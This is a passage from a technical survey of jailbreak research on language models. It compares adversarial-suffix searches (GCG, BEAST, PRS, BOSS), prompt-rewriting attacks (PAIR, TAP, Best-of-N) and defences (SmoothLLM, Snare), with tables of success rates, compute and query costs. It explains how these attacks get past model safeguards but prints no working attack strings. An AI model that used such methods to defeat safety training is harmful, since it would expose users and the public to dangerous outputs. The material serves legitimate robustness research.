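1. The software makes $N$ copies and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random. It alters the whole prompt, because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it begins.
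2. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each reply is harmful.
3. If more than half of the replies are harmful, the software returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless replies.

Changing a character often makes the tokenizer split a word into different tokens, so it affects the suffix like a random token swap. GCG has to score 512 promising swaps to find one good one, which suggests that a random swap will usually damage the suffix, and several at once will damage it more. The request itself remains understandable because a language model can handle a few typing errors.

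In tests by Robey and colleagues, GCG suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2 without the defence. When the defence made more than six copies of each prompt and replaced random characters in each copy, the rates fell below 1% on both models.

The vote helps only if the suffix usually fails after an alteration. If each altered copy succeeds independently with probability $p$, the attack gets through with probability

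$$\sum_{j > N/2} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j}.$$

For ten copies and $p = 0.2$, this is 0.6%. For $p = 0.6$ it is 63%, slightly worse than with a single copy.

GCG's suffixes may be less brittle than the headline result suggests. Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters can push its success rate below 1%. But when they ran SmoothLLM with two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, GCG still got through on 14% of requests to Vicuna. With two copies, an attack gets through only if it succeeds on both, so it must have succeeded on single copies at least 14% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the judge. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often made the model complain about meaningless text, and that some judges counted this complaint as a successful attack.

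They also derived a guarantee for the defence, which assumes that a suffix always fails once $k$ or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption and found that success falls gradually. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with $k$ characters replaced, they fitted the curve

$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

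This gives 21% after one change and 4% after six, and never falls below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a suffix rarely succeeds after $k$ changes, for example at most 5% of the time after six. This assumption is more realistic, but it depends on measurements of known suffixes. They point out that PAIR's prompts would need more changes to reach the same 5%.

Neither group tested BEAST. Its suffixes are closer to ordinary text than GCG's, which might help them survive typing errors. But BEAST's search, like GCG's, picks each token for its effect in one exact sequence, so those errors might still make the suffixes fail.

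With 20 copies, the model has to write 20 replies to every prompt, and the judge has to check them all. In *Snare*'s comparison, SmoothLLM added an average delay of 39 seconds. Altering the text also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. Most such variants need a second language model to rewrite prompts or judge replies. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* argues that the second model adds a lot of computation and may need defending as well.

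Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to do more work than the defender, because GCG sends about 256,000 queries to make one suffix while SmoothLLM needs at most 20 or so per prompt. But the attacker searches only once per suffix, while the defender has to run the extra queries for every user, nearly all of whom are harmless. BEAST also scores far fewer candidates than GCG, and an attacker can reuse a universal suffix on many requests without searching again.

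### Snare: traps in the loss

Snare, published in February 2026, is a training method meant to make the search either stall on suffixes that don't work or end with a suffix that contains recognisable tokens. The researchers choose 100 rare tokens as traps and train a small set of added weights, leaving the original model unchanged. For a random suffix $S$, let $S'$ be the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap. The training has four aims besides preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

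- The loss of $S'$ should be lower than the loss of $S$ by at least a fixed margin, so that adding a trap looks like progress.
- The gradient should rank a trap token as the most promising replacement.
- The loss of $S'$ should stay above a fixed floor, so that the target string remains unlikely.
- After $S'$, a harmless reply that isn't a refusal should be more probable than the target string.

Suppose $S$ has a loss of 5.0, the margin is 0.5 and the floor is 3.0 (all invented numbers). The loss of $S'$ then has to lie between 3.0 and 4.5. $S'$ would rank above $S$ in a search, but the target string would have a probability of at most 5%. The training compares traps only with random suffixes. If a search reached a suffix with a loss of 2.0, no trap at or above the floor could have a lower loss.

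The researchers tested Snare on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 requests per model and five suffix attacks. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table compares average success rates for some of the defences tested.

| Defence | Average success rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 36% | 0.09 seconds |
| SmoothLLM | 23% | 38.8 seconds |
| WildGuard, a separate model that checks prompts | under 1% | 2.3 seconds |
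| Snare | 8%, or 1% without traced successes | almost none |

*Snare* reports the 1% as its main result, but that figure excludes successful attacks whose suffixes contained enough trap tokens to be recognised. In total, 124 of 1,500 attacks succeeded, and the software traced 109 of them. Tracing a successful attack doesn't prevent the harmful reply unless the service also uses the trace to block it. The check is quick enough to be used this way, though on Vicuna-13B it also flagged about 5% of harmless texts.

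The tracing rate of 88% depends heavily on one attack, Transfer, which accounted for 91 of the successes. Snare traced all 91 of these, and 18 (55%) of the 33 successes by the other four attacks.

It is also unclear how much the traps contribute to the defence. Only 20% of the suffixes that GCG found on the defended Qwen model contained a trap token, yet none of its attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed any one of the four aims from the training, GCG's success rate stayed at 1% or less. The training seems to make the target string harder to reach, whether or not the search runs into a trap. On all three models, the loss during the search stayed higher with the defence than without it.

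The decoy replies matter more against AutoDAN (Liu), which stops as soon as a reply contains no refusal phrase. On the defended models, it stopped with a false success on 96% to 100% of requests. Its near-zero success rate is therefore partly due to this crude stopping rule.

The researchers also gave GCG full knowledge of the trap tokens and up to 4,000 steps on Qwen, and it still succeeded on none of the requests. This check is useful but not the hardest available, because GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended model, while PRS had succeeded on 94%.

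None of the five attacks is a beam search. BEAST draws its candidates from the model's own predictions, which would seldom include tokens chosen for their rarity, so the results for GCG may not apply to BEAST. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

### Safety training and the loss

Ordinary safety training also raises the loss at the start of a search, because a model that is more inclined to refuse gives the target string a lower probability. The search may still be able to lower it. Snare trained the same three models to give plain refusals to the same harmful requests. AutoDAN (Liu)'s success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, but on Qwen it went from 61% to 62%.

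Newer safety training has not made models more robust to every attack. In Boreiko and colleagues' test without the fluency limit, GCG's success rate fell from 36% on Llama-2-7B to 10% on Llama 3.1 8B, while PRS's rose from 82% to 97%. PRS's successful suffixes for Llama 2 relied heavily on token pairs that never occurred in the trillion tokens of text, while those for Llama 3.1 used more common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish.

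Gemma-7B was the most resistant of the ten models to PRS. The search quickly made the target opening probable, but the model often refused immediately after writing it. This happened only with the safety-focused system message. In those cases, as in Geisler and colleagues' test on a related Gemma model, a low loss didn't guarantee a harmful answer.

### Adapted attacks and developers' own tests

The main objection to much of this evidence is that defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks adapted to them (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). BEAST's 70% under a perplexity filter has this limitation, since Sadasivan and colleagues describe no change to the search to account for the filter. Robey and colleagues did optimise suffixes against a simplified version of SmoothLLM, and these worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.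 Boreiko and colleagues' comparison is the most informative of the three because they adapted every attack they tested.

Developers' own tests have moved towards other kinds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes two jailbreak tests, both run without the extra classifiers that protect the public service. One uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. In the other, attackers adjust their approach over several turns of conversation, and the model fails if any of $n$ attempts gets harmful help. The card's jailbreak section reports no beam search or other token-by-token suffix search. OpenAI is in the best position to run one, because outsiders don't have the model's weights.

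On the fixed prompts, the new model refused more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the improvement because, as OpenAI explains, the attacker models wrote those prompts to get past earlier models. To test whether the training generalised, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. Refusals are only one layer of protection against misuse for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *path to astra* also lists safety classifiers and offline detection.

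Independent testers have also found that attacks work better when they adapt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the models' remaining failures came from attacks that improved their prompts over repeated attempts. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds a third model and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree.

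Robustness can also vary greatly by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. A high refusal rate on the topics a developer has worked hardest to protect is therefore weak evidence of robustness on other topics.

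## Counting the cost: time, queries and computation

A success rate means little without knowing the effort behind it, which researchers measure in running time, calls to the target model, money or FLOPs (floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer carries out). PAIR, which rewrites whole requests, takes less effort than GCG by every measure in this table, but the ratio ranges from 10 to more than 25,000 depending on the unit.

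| Unit | Target model | PAIR | GCG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Vicuna-13B | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours | 190 |
| Calls to the target | Vicuna-13B | 10 | 256,000 | 25,600 |
| FLOPs to reach 50% success | Qwen2.5-7B | 39 trillion | 400 trillion | 10 |

The times and calls come from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR. The FLOPs come from *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), whose GCG searches were far shorter and ran on a different model.

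### What each unit leaves out

Running time depends on the graphics card, the software and how many candidates the program scores at once. A GCG run of 500 steps takes about 37 minutes at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured on an A100, while Chao and colleagues needed 1.8 hours on the same type of card. Their target model had 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, but that difference accounts for less than a doubling of the running time.

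The amount of work in a call differs greatly between methods. In a GCG call, the model reads a prompt of about 100 tokens and returns probabilities. In a PAIR call, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target writes a reply of up to 150 tokens, and a judge reads the result.

Chao and colleagues also average PAIR's calls over successful attacks only. PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests to Vicuna-13B with an average of 10 calls, and on 4 of 100 requests to Llama 2 with an average of 56. It stops after 90 calls if it hasn't succeeded, and including those failed searches raises the average to about 22 calls per success on Vicuna and about 2,200 on Llama 2. By this count, a success on Llama 2 takes about 100 times as many calls as one on Vicuna, while the published averages differ by a factor of less than six.

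Money is the easiest unit to understand. PAIR cost less than three cents per request, but that price reflects what companies charged for access to their models at the time. GCG has no comparable price because it runs on the attacker's own graphics card. It needed 72 gigabytes of graphics memory, while PAIR needed 366 megabytes of ordinary memory because the models ran on other people's computers.

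FLOPs don't depend on prices or hardware, and researchers can use them to compare searches that work in different ways. They don't account for memory limits, delays or whether the work can run in parallel, and outsiders can't calculate them for a closed model whose size is secret.

### The computation in a beam search

For each token a model reads, it uses nearly every parameter once, multiplying a number by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token. For $n$ scorings on a model with $P$ parameters, where each scoring processes $T$ tokens, the total is about

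$$n \times 2 \times P \times T.$$

Ehghaghi et al. and *Claudini* both use this approximation. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which is small for short prompts. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

Take BEAST's standard search of 8,775 scorings. Suppose the target model has 7 billion parameters and each scoring processes 100 tokens, including the template, the request, the suffix and the target string. One scoring then takes $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, and the whole search takes

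$$8{,}775 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 100 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{16}.$$

For a full GCG run, the same formula gives

$$500 \times 512 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 100 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{17}.$$

GCG's 500 gradients add less than 1% to its computation. By this estimate, GCG needs 29 times as much computation as BEAST because it scores 29 times as many candidates and the other factors cancel.

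Dividing these calculated figures by the measured times gives plausible speeds for the cards used. BEAST's full search took Sadasivan and colleagues 2.65 minutes, which implies about 77 trillion operations per second on their card. A GCG step of 4.4 seconds implies about 160 trillion per second on an A100.

The totals leave out the replies used to test the finished suffix, but five replies of 250 tokens each would add only about 0.2% to BEAST's total. PAIR has no scoring step that takes little computation, so it uses nearly all of its computation to write and judge text.

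### Reusing work on the shared beginning

A program can reduce BEAST's computation further by storing intermediate results. Later tokens don't affect the results for earlier ones, so if two prompts begin with the same 70 tokens, the program needs to process those 70 only once.

BEAST's candidates share long beginnings. The 15 extensions of a partial suffix have the same template, request and earlier suffix tokens, and differ only in the last token of the suffix. After that token come the text that closes the user's turn and the target string, which the program has to process again for every candidate. If these parts total 30 tokens, including the new suffix token, the search takes

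$$8{,}775 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 30 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}$$

With reuse, the search takes less than a third of the FLOPs it takes without reuse. The program also has to process the request once at the start, but this adds almost nothing. The saving grows with the length of the request. Adding 1,000 tokens to the request would multiply the computation by about 11 without reuse, but would hardly change it with reuse.

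The stored results stay valid because BEAST never changes an earlier token. When GCG replaces a suffix token, the program has to recompute everything from that token on, though it can still reuse the results for the request and any earlier suffix tokens. If the 100 tokens consist of 51 before the suffix, 20 in the suffix and 29 after it, a swap at a random suffix position leaves about 40 tokens to process on average.

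| Search | Scorings | FLOPs without reuse | FLOPs with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, 40 tokens | 8,775 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu), 40 tokens | 82,000 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| GCG, 500 steps | 256,000 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^17 |

The figures in this table are again calculations. Reusing stored results increases BEAST's advantage over GCG from 29-fold to about 38-fold, so most of the advantage comes from scoring fewer candidates. The stored results take up graphics memory, which can limit how many candidates the program scores at once.

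### BEAST and GCG at equal computation

A search that takes less computation may also find worse suffixes, so it isn't necessarily more efficient. *Claudini* gave 33 published methods the same budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs, about eight times what a full BEAST search needs without reuse. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token suffix with no request before it. Averaged over five models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43 and BEAST 13.58, which put BEAST in 29th place.

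On Llama 2 the losses were 4.15 for GCG and 11.34 for BEAST. Their size suggests they are averages per target token. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$, which is lower than BEAST's.

This task suits BEAST badly because its candidates resemble natural text, which is a poor way to make a model output ten unrelated tokens. A compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" is much easier to elicit. The ranking also doesn't predict success at overcoming refusals. PRS, a random search, far outperformed GCG in Boreiko and colleagues' jailbreak test. In this test, the researchers removed its handwritten template, and it finished only two places above BEAST. Still, the result is strong evidence that GCG is much better than BEAST at lowering an arbitrary loss when both have plenty of computation.

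Attack methods that AI agents wrote and tuned beat all the published ones at equal computation, so tests with default settings understate what a search can achieve.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how BEAST's success grows with computation. Most targets were classifiers, such as spam detectors, and an attack succeeded if it made the model mislabel a text it had previously labelled correctly. Their version of BEAST used a beam width and branching factor of 7 and built suffixes of 25 tokens, so a full run scored candidates 1,176 times. Because a classifier doesn't predict next tokens, the candidates came from a small separate language model.

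The success rates of both BEAST and GCG rose smoothly with computation, and neither attack had a threshold below which it was useless or above which it stopped improving. Larger models often needed a somewhat greater increase in computation for the same gain. These results don't establish that success rises as smoothly in attacks on refusals, where a suffix has to change a whole reply instead of a single label.

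Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's computation with that of a defender who trained the model on successful attacks. When both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size tested. But the advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, a large enough model could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. That would be a long extrapolation from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

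### Risk-compute curves

A single success rate doesn't show how quickly an attack works. In a June 2026 paper, Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot the share of requests on which an attack succeeds against the average computation spent per request. Each point on this risk-compute curve corresponds to a maximum number of steps. Once an attack succeeds on a request, that request uses no more computation.

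Suppose an attack on ten requests takes 5 units of computation per request at each step. It breaks four requests in the first step and two more in the second. After one step, the risk is 40% and the average computation per request is 5 units. Only six requests need a second step, so after two steps the risk is 60% and the average is $5 + 0.6 \times 5 = 8$ units. The computation needed for 50% risk is 8 units, the average at the first point on the curve where risk is at least 50%.

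This table gives that quantity, in trillions of FLOPs, for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 HarmBench requests. The template attack inserts each request into a randomly chosen, prewritten prompt that disguises it.

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Success on 7B within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 174 | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR | 16 | 34 | 39 | 97% |
| Templates | 8 | 13 | 23 | 94% |

On the 7B model, GCG needed ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. An attacker who wanted any harmful answer with the least computation would have no reason to search for a suffix on this model.

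However, the GCG runs scored only 128 candidates per step for at most ten steps, or 1,280 in total, compared with 256,000 in a standard run. By the paper's formula, one step on the 7B model takes nearly 200 trillion FLOPs, so the 400 trillion is enough for only about two steps per request. If two steps were enough to break half of the requests, many of them probably needed little optimisation. When a model never reaches 50% risk under GCG in this study, as happened with Qwen3-4B, this shows only that ten steps weren't enough.

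The totals also seem to leave out part of the judge's work. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads roughly 2,000 tokens per reply, which should take about 32 trillion FLOPs. That is four times the total reported for the template attack on the smallest model. Counting all of the judge's work would add the same amount to every step and so narrow the gap between GCG and the other two attacks.

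The computation GCG needed to reach 50% risk grew 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the larger models are more resistant to GCG, but most of this growth comes from model size. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each scoring takes 14 times as many FLOPs, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for extra steps. The fall in GCG's success within ten steps, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence of resistance.

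Comparing two versions of one model avoids this problem. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% on the original to 75% on SafeRL, and the computation it needed for 50% risk rose from 31 to 45 trillion FLOPs. GCG's success rate, however, rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training used attacks written in natural language, which may be why it gave no protection against gibberish suffixes. On SafeRL, the template attack needed about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others.

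Some attacks never reach 50% risk, so the paper adds a second measure, average efficiency. This is the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the largest average computation used. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% risk, but PAIR was seven times as efficient.

The study includes no beam search. A BEAST search of width 3 would fit within its budgets, because 351 scorings take about 490 trillion FLOPs without reuse and about 150 trillion with it. A search of that size succeeded on most requests to Vicuna-7B in the original BEAST experiment, though Vicuna is an easier target and the judging was more lenient. A full BEAST search at width 15 would need about 30 times the 400 trillion FLOPs reported for GCG.

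### Counting calls to the target

He, Wen and colleagues argue in *Fair ASR* (August 2026) that, for attacks on closed models, calls to the target are a better measure of budget than FLOPs. Every such attack has to send prompts to the target, and anyone can count them. Companies can also restrict calls, by limiting how many prompts a user may send or by suspending suspicious accounts. He, Wen and colleagues count each reply as one call and report the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within $B$ calls.

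One comparison covers eleven attacks, none of which needs access to the target's weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking of two of them depended on the number of calls allowed. Within 5 calls, TAP's tree of rewritten prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests, while Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led with 96.0% against 91.5%. Either method could therefore appear better if a paper reported only one of these budgets.

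He et al. also report the average number of calls, counting every failure as the full 100 calls, which avoids the problem with PAIR's published averages. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, PAIR succeeded on 30.5% of requests and averaged 79 calls.

An attack can make fewer calls to the target by doing more work elsewhere. ReNeLLM, which has a language model disguise the request, succeeded on nearly 99% of requests with an average of four calls. But it calls its own models repeatedly before it sends anything to the target, so He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's model separately. Among the attacks that use a language model to write prompts, none needed the fewest calls of both kinds.

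The limits of counting calls are clearest with beam search. An attacker who runs BEAST on a private copy of an open model can make all 8,775 scorings without contacting anyone, then send the finished suffix to a public service in a single call. BEAST would then be among the attacks that need the fewest calls. If the attacker instead needed the service to return probabilities for every scoring, BEAST would take 8,775 calls, far above the limit of 100. Counting calls therefore makes sense for attacks that rely on a company's replies, but FLOPs are a more useful measure for searches on the attacker's own hardware.

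### A penalty for extra steps

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, combine success and effort in one number. Let $S$ be 1 if the attack succeeds on a request and 0 if it fails, $K$ the number of steps after the first, and $N$ the largest number of extra steps allowed. The score for the request is

$$\max\left\{0,\; S - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}.$$

An attack that succeeds immediately scores 1, one that succeeds halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one that succeeds at the end scores 0.8. A failed attack scores 0. The penalty grows with the square of the number of steps, so early steps lower the score only slightly. The score penalizes slower attacks because every extra call gives the company running the model another chance to notice them.

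In the tests, published in October 2026, GCG had 250 steps and PAIR had 20.

| Model | GCG, plain | GCG, penalised | PAIR, plain | PAIR, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

PAIR loses exactly a fifth of its success rate on every model, which is the maximum penalty. Its runs always used all 20 steps, so we can't tell from the penalty how early PAIR could have stopped. For GCG, $K$ is the step that produced the suffix with the lowest loss. GCG loses 15% to 16% of its success rate, which implies that the best suffix typically appeared nearly nine tenths of the way through the run.

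The bigger problem is that the formula divides each attack's steps by that attack's own maximum. A GCG success at step 250 and a PAIR success at step 20 get the same penalty, although one GCG step can involve hundreds of scorings. Giving an attack a larger budget also lowers the penalty for a success at a given step. The metric can compare runs of one method with the same limit, but it doesn't reliably show whether GCG or PAIR takes more effort. Beam search would have the same problem, because a step could mean one added token or one of the 225 scorings used to choose it.

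Unlike a risk-compute curve, the penalised score depends on an arbitrary constant, the maximum penalty. If this is set to 0.2, a method that succeeds on 60% of requests at the last possible moment still scores higher than one that succeeds on 45% immediately.

### Diminishing returns from repeated sampling

Best-of-N is a useful baseline for search methods because it doesn't use the result of one attempt to choose the next. It randomly changes a request, for example by altering its capitalization or shuffling characters, sends it to the target, and repeats this until a judge accepts a reply. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests, and people checked the replies that the automatic judge had flagged.

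| Variations per request | GPT-4o, success | GPT-4o, cost | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | $9 | 41% | $14 |
| 1,000 | 74% | $87 | 63% | $135 |
| 10,000 | 89% | $866 | 78% | $1,352 |

Hughes and colleagues give these as total costs, including the judge. The attack stops once it succeeds, yet the costs rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of variations, so the larger sums may be too high. For cheaper targets, such as GPT-4o mini, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

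On GPT-4o, the first $9 bought 49 percentage points of success, while the last $779 bought another 14. The success rate approximately follows

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of variations and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. Fitting this curve to GPT-4o's results at 100 and 10,000 variations gives $b \approx 0.38$, and the curve then predicts 75% at 1,000, close to the measured 74%. Each tenfold increase in the number of variations multiplies the left-hand side by about 0.41. If the pattern continued, 100,000 variations would reach about 95% and cost $8,660.

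As with SALSA's repeated tries, the slowdown probably reflects differences between requests, since the easy ones fall early and only the hard ones remain.

Because the curve is regular, testing can also use fewer variations. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 variations to predict success at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models, so a developer who relied on them could underestimate the risk.

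Sending a successful Best-of-N prompt again produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so some of the method's queries go towards getting a lucky reply rather than finding a reliable prompt. A suffix search uses its queries and computation to optimise a prompt that may work repeatedly.

### How costs change with newer models

All these figures apply only to particular pairs of attack and model. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, reimplemented 30 published attacks and tested them on ten models. Their version of PAIR succeeded on 64% of requests to GPT-4, close to the 62% originally reported. TAP reached 86% on GPT-4o but 0% on GPT-5.1, so the number of calls per success on GPT-5.1 can't be calculated from that test.

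Other attacks still worked on GPT-5.1, the newer model. The average success rate across all 30 attacks was 29.5%, and the best reached 94%. A developer who measured only the resources TAP needed would conclude that the model was very hard to break, but an attacker could choose another method.

The measures above exclude the labour of getting an attack to run, which used to be a large part of the work. Fang and colleagues had AI agents read each paper and write the code, which took an average of 28 minutes per attack. Their system doesn't yet cover searches that need more than the model's replies, such as BEAST and GCG.

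## Width against depth, and suffixes meant for several models

The same amount of computation can be used for one long search or several short ones. A standard GCG run uses it all on a single suffix, swapping one token at each of 500 steps. BOSS, a method from September 2026, spreads the 500 steps over several suffixes and gets much better results. Based on its ablations, most of the gain appears to come from how it chooses the final suffix.

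### Ten short runs instead of one long one

*Breadth Beats Depth*, the paper that introduces BOSS, applies it to universal suffixes, which the search optimises on 20 HarmBench requests at once.

1. The program makes ten GCG runs of 30 steps each from the same starting suffix. They end with different suffixes because GCG picks its trial swaps at random.
2. A selection score picks the best four of the ten.
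3. GCG continues each of the four for another 50 steps.
4. The same score picks the final suffix from all 14, the ten early ones and the four continued ones.

The total is again $10 \times 30 + 4 \times 50 = 500$ steps. The search ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where success rose from 44% to 79%. Average success on seven other models rose from 53% to 70%.

BOSS resembles a beam search over whole suffixes, but it discards candidates only once before the final choice, while BEAST discards them after every token. A suffix that improves slowly at first therefore has 30 steps before it can be discarded.

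### How much of the gain comes from width

GCG ranks universal suffixes by their average loss over the training requests, which can hide a request on which a suffix fails completely. BOSS's score combines that average with the average over the hardest half of the requests. It rescales both so that the best suffix in the pool gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then adds them with weights of 0.45 and 0.20. The following example uses invented losses.

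| Suffix | Losses on four requests | Average | Average of hardest two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pebble | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| saddle | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| winter | 2.0, 2.0, 2.2, 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.20 | 0.65 |

"Pebble" has the best plain average, although with it the target string has a probability of only 4% on the fourth request. "Saddle" has the best new score. BOSS also prioritizes suffixes that bring the most requests, or nearly the most, below a fixed loss.

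The ablations apply the new score to only one of the two choices and use the plain average for the other.

| Search | Success on Llama 2 | Average on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| One GCG run | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| Ten runs, new score picks the four to continue | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Ten runs, new score picks the final suffix | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Ten runs, new score picks both | 78.7% | 69.7% |

No experiment used ten runs with the plain average for both choices, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it does allow a rough estimate. When the new score picks the four suffixes to continue, using it for the final choice as well adds 12.7 points on the other models. Using it to pick those four adds 3.1 points when it already makes the final choice. If these effects add up, ten short runs with the plain average would reach about 54% on the other models, only slightly better than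 one long run. On Llama 2, the same calculation gives 41.5%, slightly worse than one long run.

Width may still matter indirectly, because a better score helps only if there are different suffixes to choose from. But a single GCG run also goes through 500 suffixes, and Liao and Sun found many working ones among those GCG discards. Applying the new score to all the suffixes from one long run would show whether BOSS needs ten runs.

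*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) also found that selection mattered more than the search. Its local search, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2, about the same as GCG's 45% with equal computation. Choosing suffixes from the history of the search and allowing a few tries instead of one raised this to 80%. Extra tries would raise the success rate on their own, so better selection accounts for only part of the gain.

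*Breadth Beats Depth* also varies the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. Several runs generally did better than one, and results often peaked at around ten. More runs leave fewer steps for the continuations. For example, sixteen runs of 30 steps would leave only 20. This experiment doesn't isolate width either, because a search with one initial run has almost nothing to select from using the selection score.

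BOSS also cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes. The paper attributes this to dividing the search into stages, but 500 steps with the same batch size should take about the same time however the program divides them, so I would not count on this saving.

### Beam settings and random noise

In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) tested how a beam search should divide a fixed amount of time between width and steps. They studied automated auditing, which looks for conversations where a model misbehaves without the user asking it to. In their version of BEAST, an auditor model drafts a user message and proposes tokens to add to it. The search favours tokens that make the target model more likely to give a reply showing the unwanted behaviour.

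Skapars and Manino tried beams of 3, 4 and 5 with an equal branching factor, and two uneven splits, 3 by 8 and 8 by 3. Changing most settings affected the result less than changing the random seed did. A few choices helped more consistently, such as adding 5 tokens at a time instead of 15 and scoring 150 tokens of the reply instead of 25. They settled on a beam of 3 by 3. When they used beam search to build the model's reply instead of the prompt, larger beams did no better than 3 by 3 and took several times as long.

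All these beams are much narrower than BEAST's usual 15 by 15, and the tuning used only 15 scenarios, so it could have missed modest effects. Even so, the amount of noise is a reason for caution about experiments with few runs, such as Sadasivan and colleagues' comparison of beam widths for universal suffixes.

The study gives some direct support for short runs. It also tested FLRT, a search that can insert, delete and swap tokens, and a few short restarts of FLRT beat one long run that used the same amount of computation. Skapars and Manino don't report how large the difference was.

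In the main comparison, which measured how strongly Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm, both searches scored lower than ordinary sampling given the same time. A judge's ratings averaged 32% of the maximum for BEAST and 34% for FLRT. Sampling eight ordinary conversations per scenario and keeping one with a high rating averaged 51%. Part of that advantage comes from using the judge's own ratings to choose the conversation, which BEAST did not do.

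### Why longer suffixes can do worse

A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust but spreads the budget over more positions. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) studied this in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, using the random search that Boreiko and colleagues call PRS. Each iteration replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more probable as the first token of the reply.

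A handwritten template surrounds the request, and the search can start from a suffix that worked on an easier request. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the template alone never succeeded. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from such a suffix added another 50 percentage points, bringing it to 100%.

Success on Gemma-7B peaked at about 25 suffix tokens when the search was limited to 1,000 iterations. Andriushchenko and colleagues give two reasons why longer suffixes did worse.

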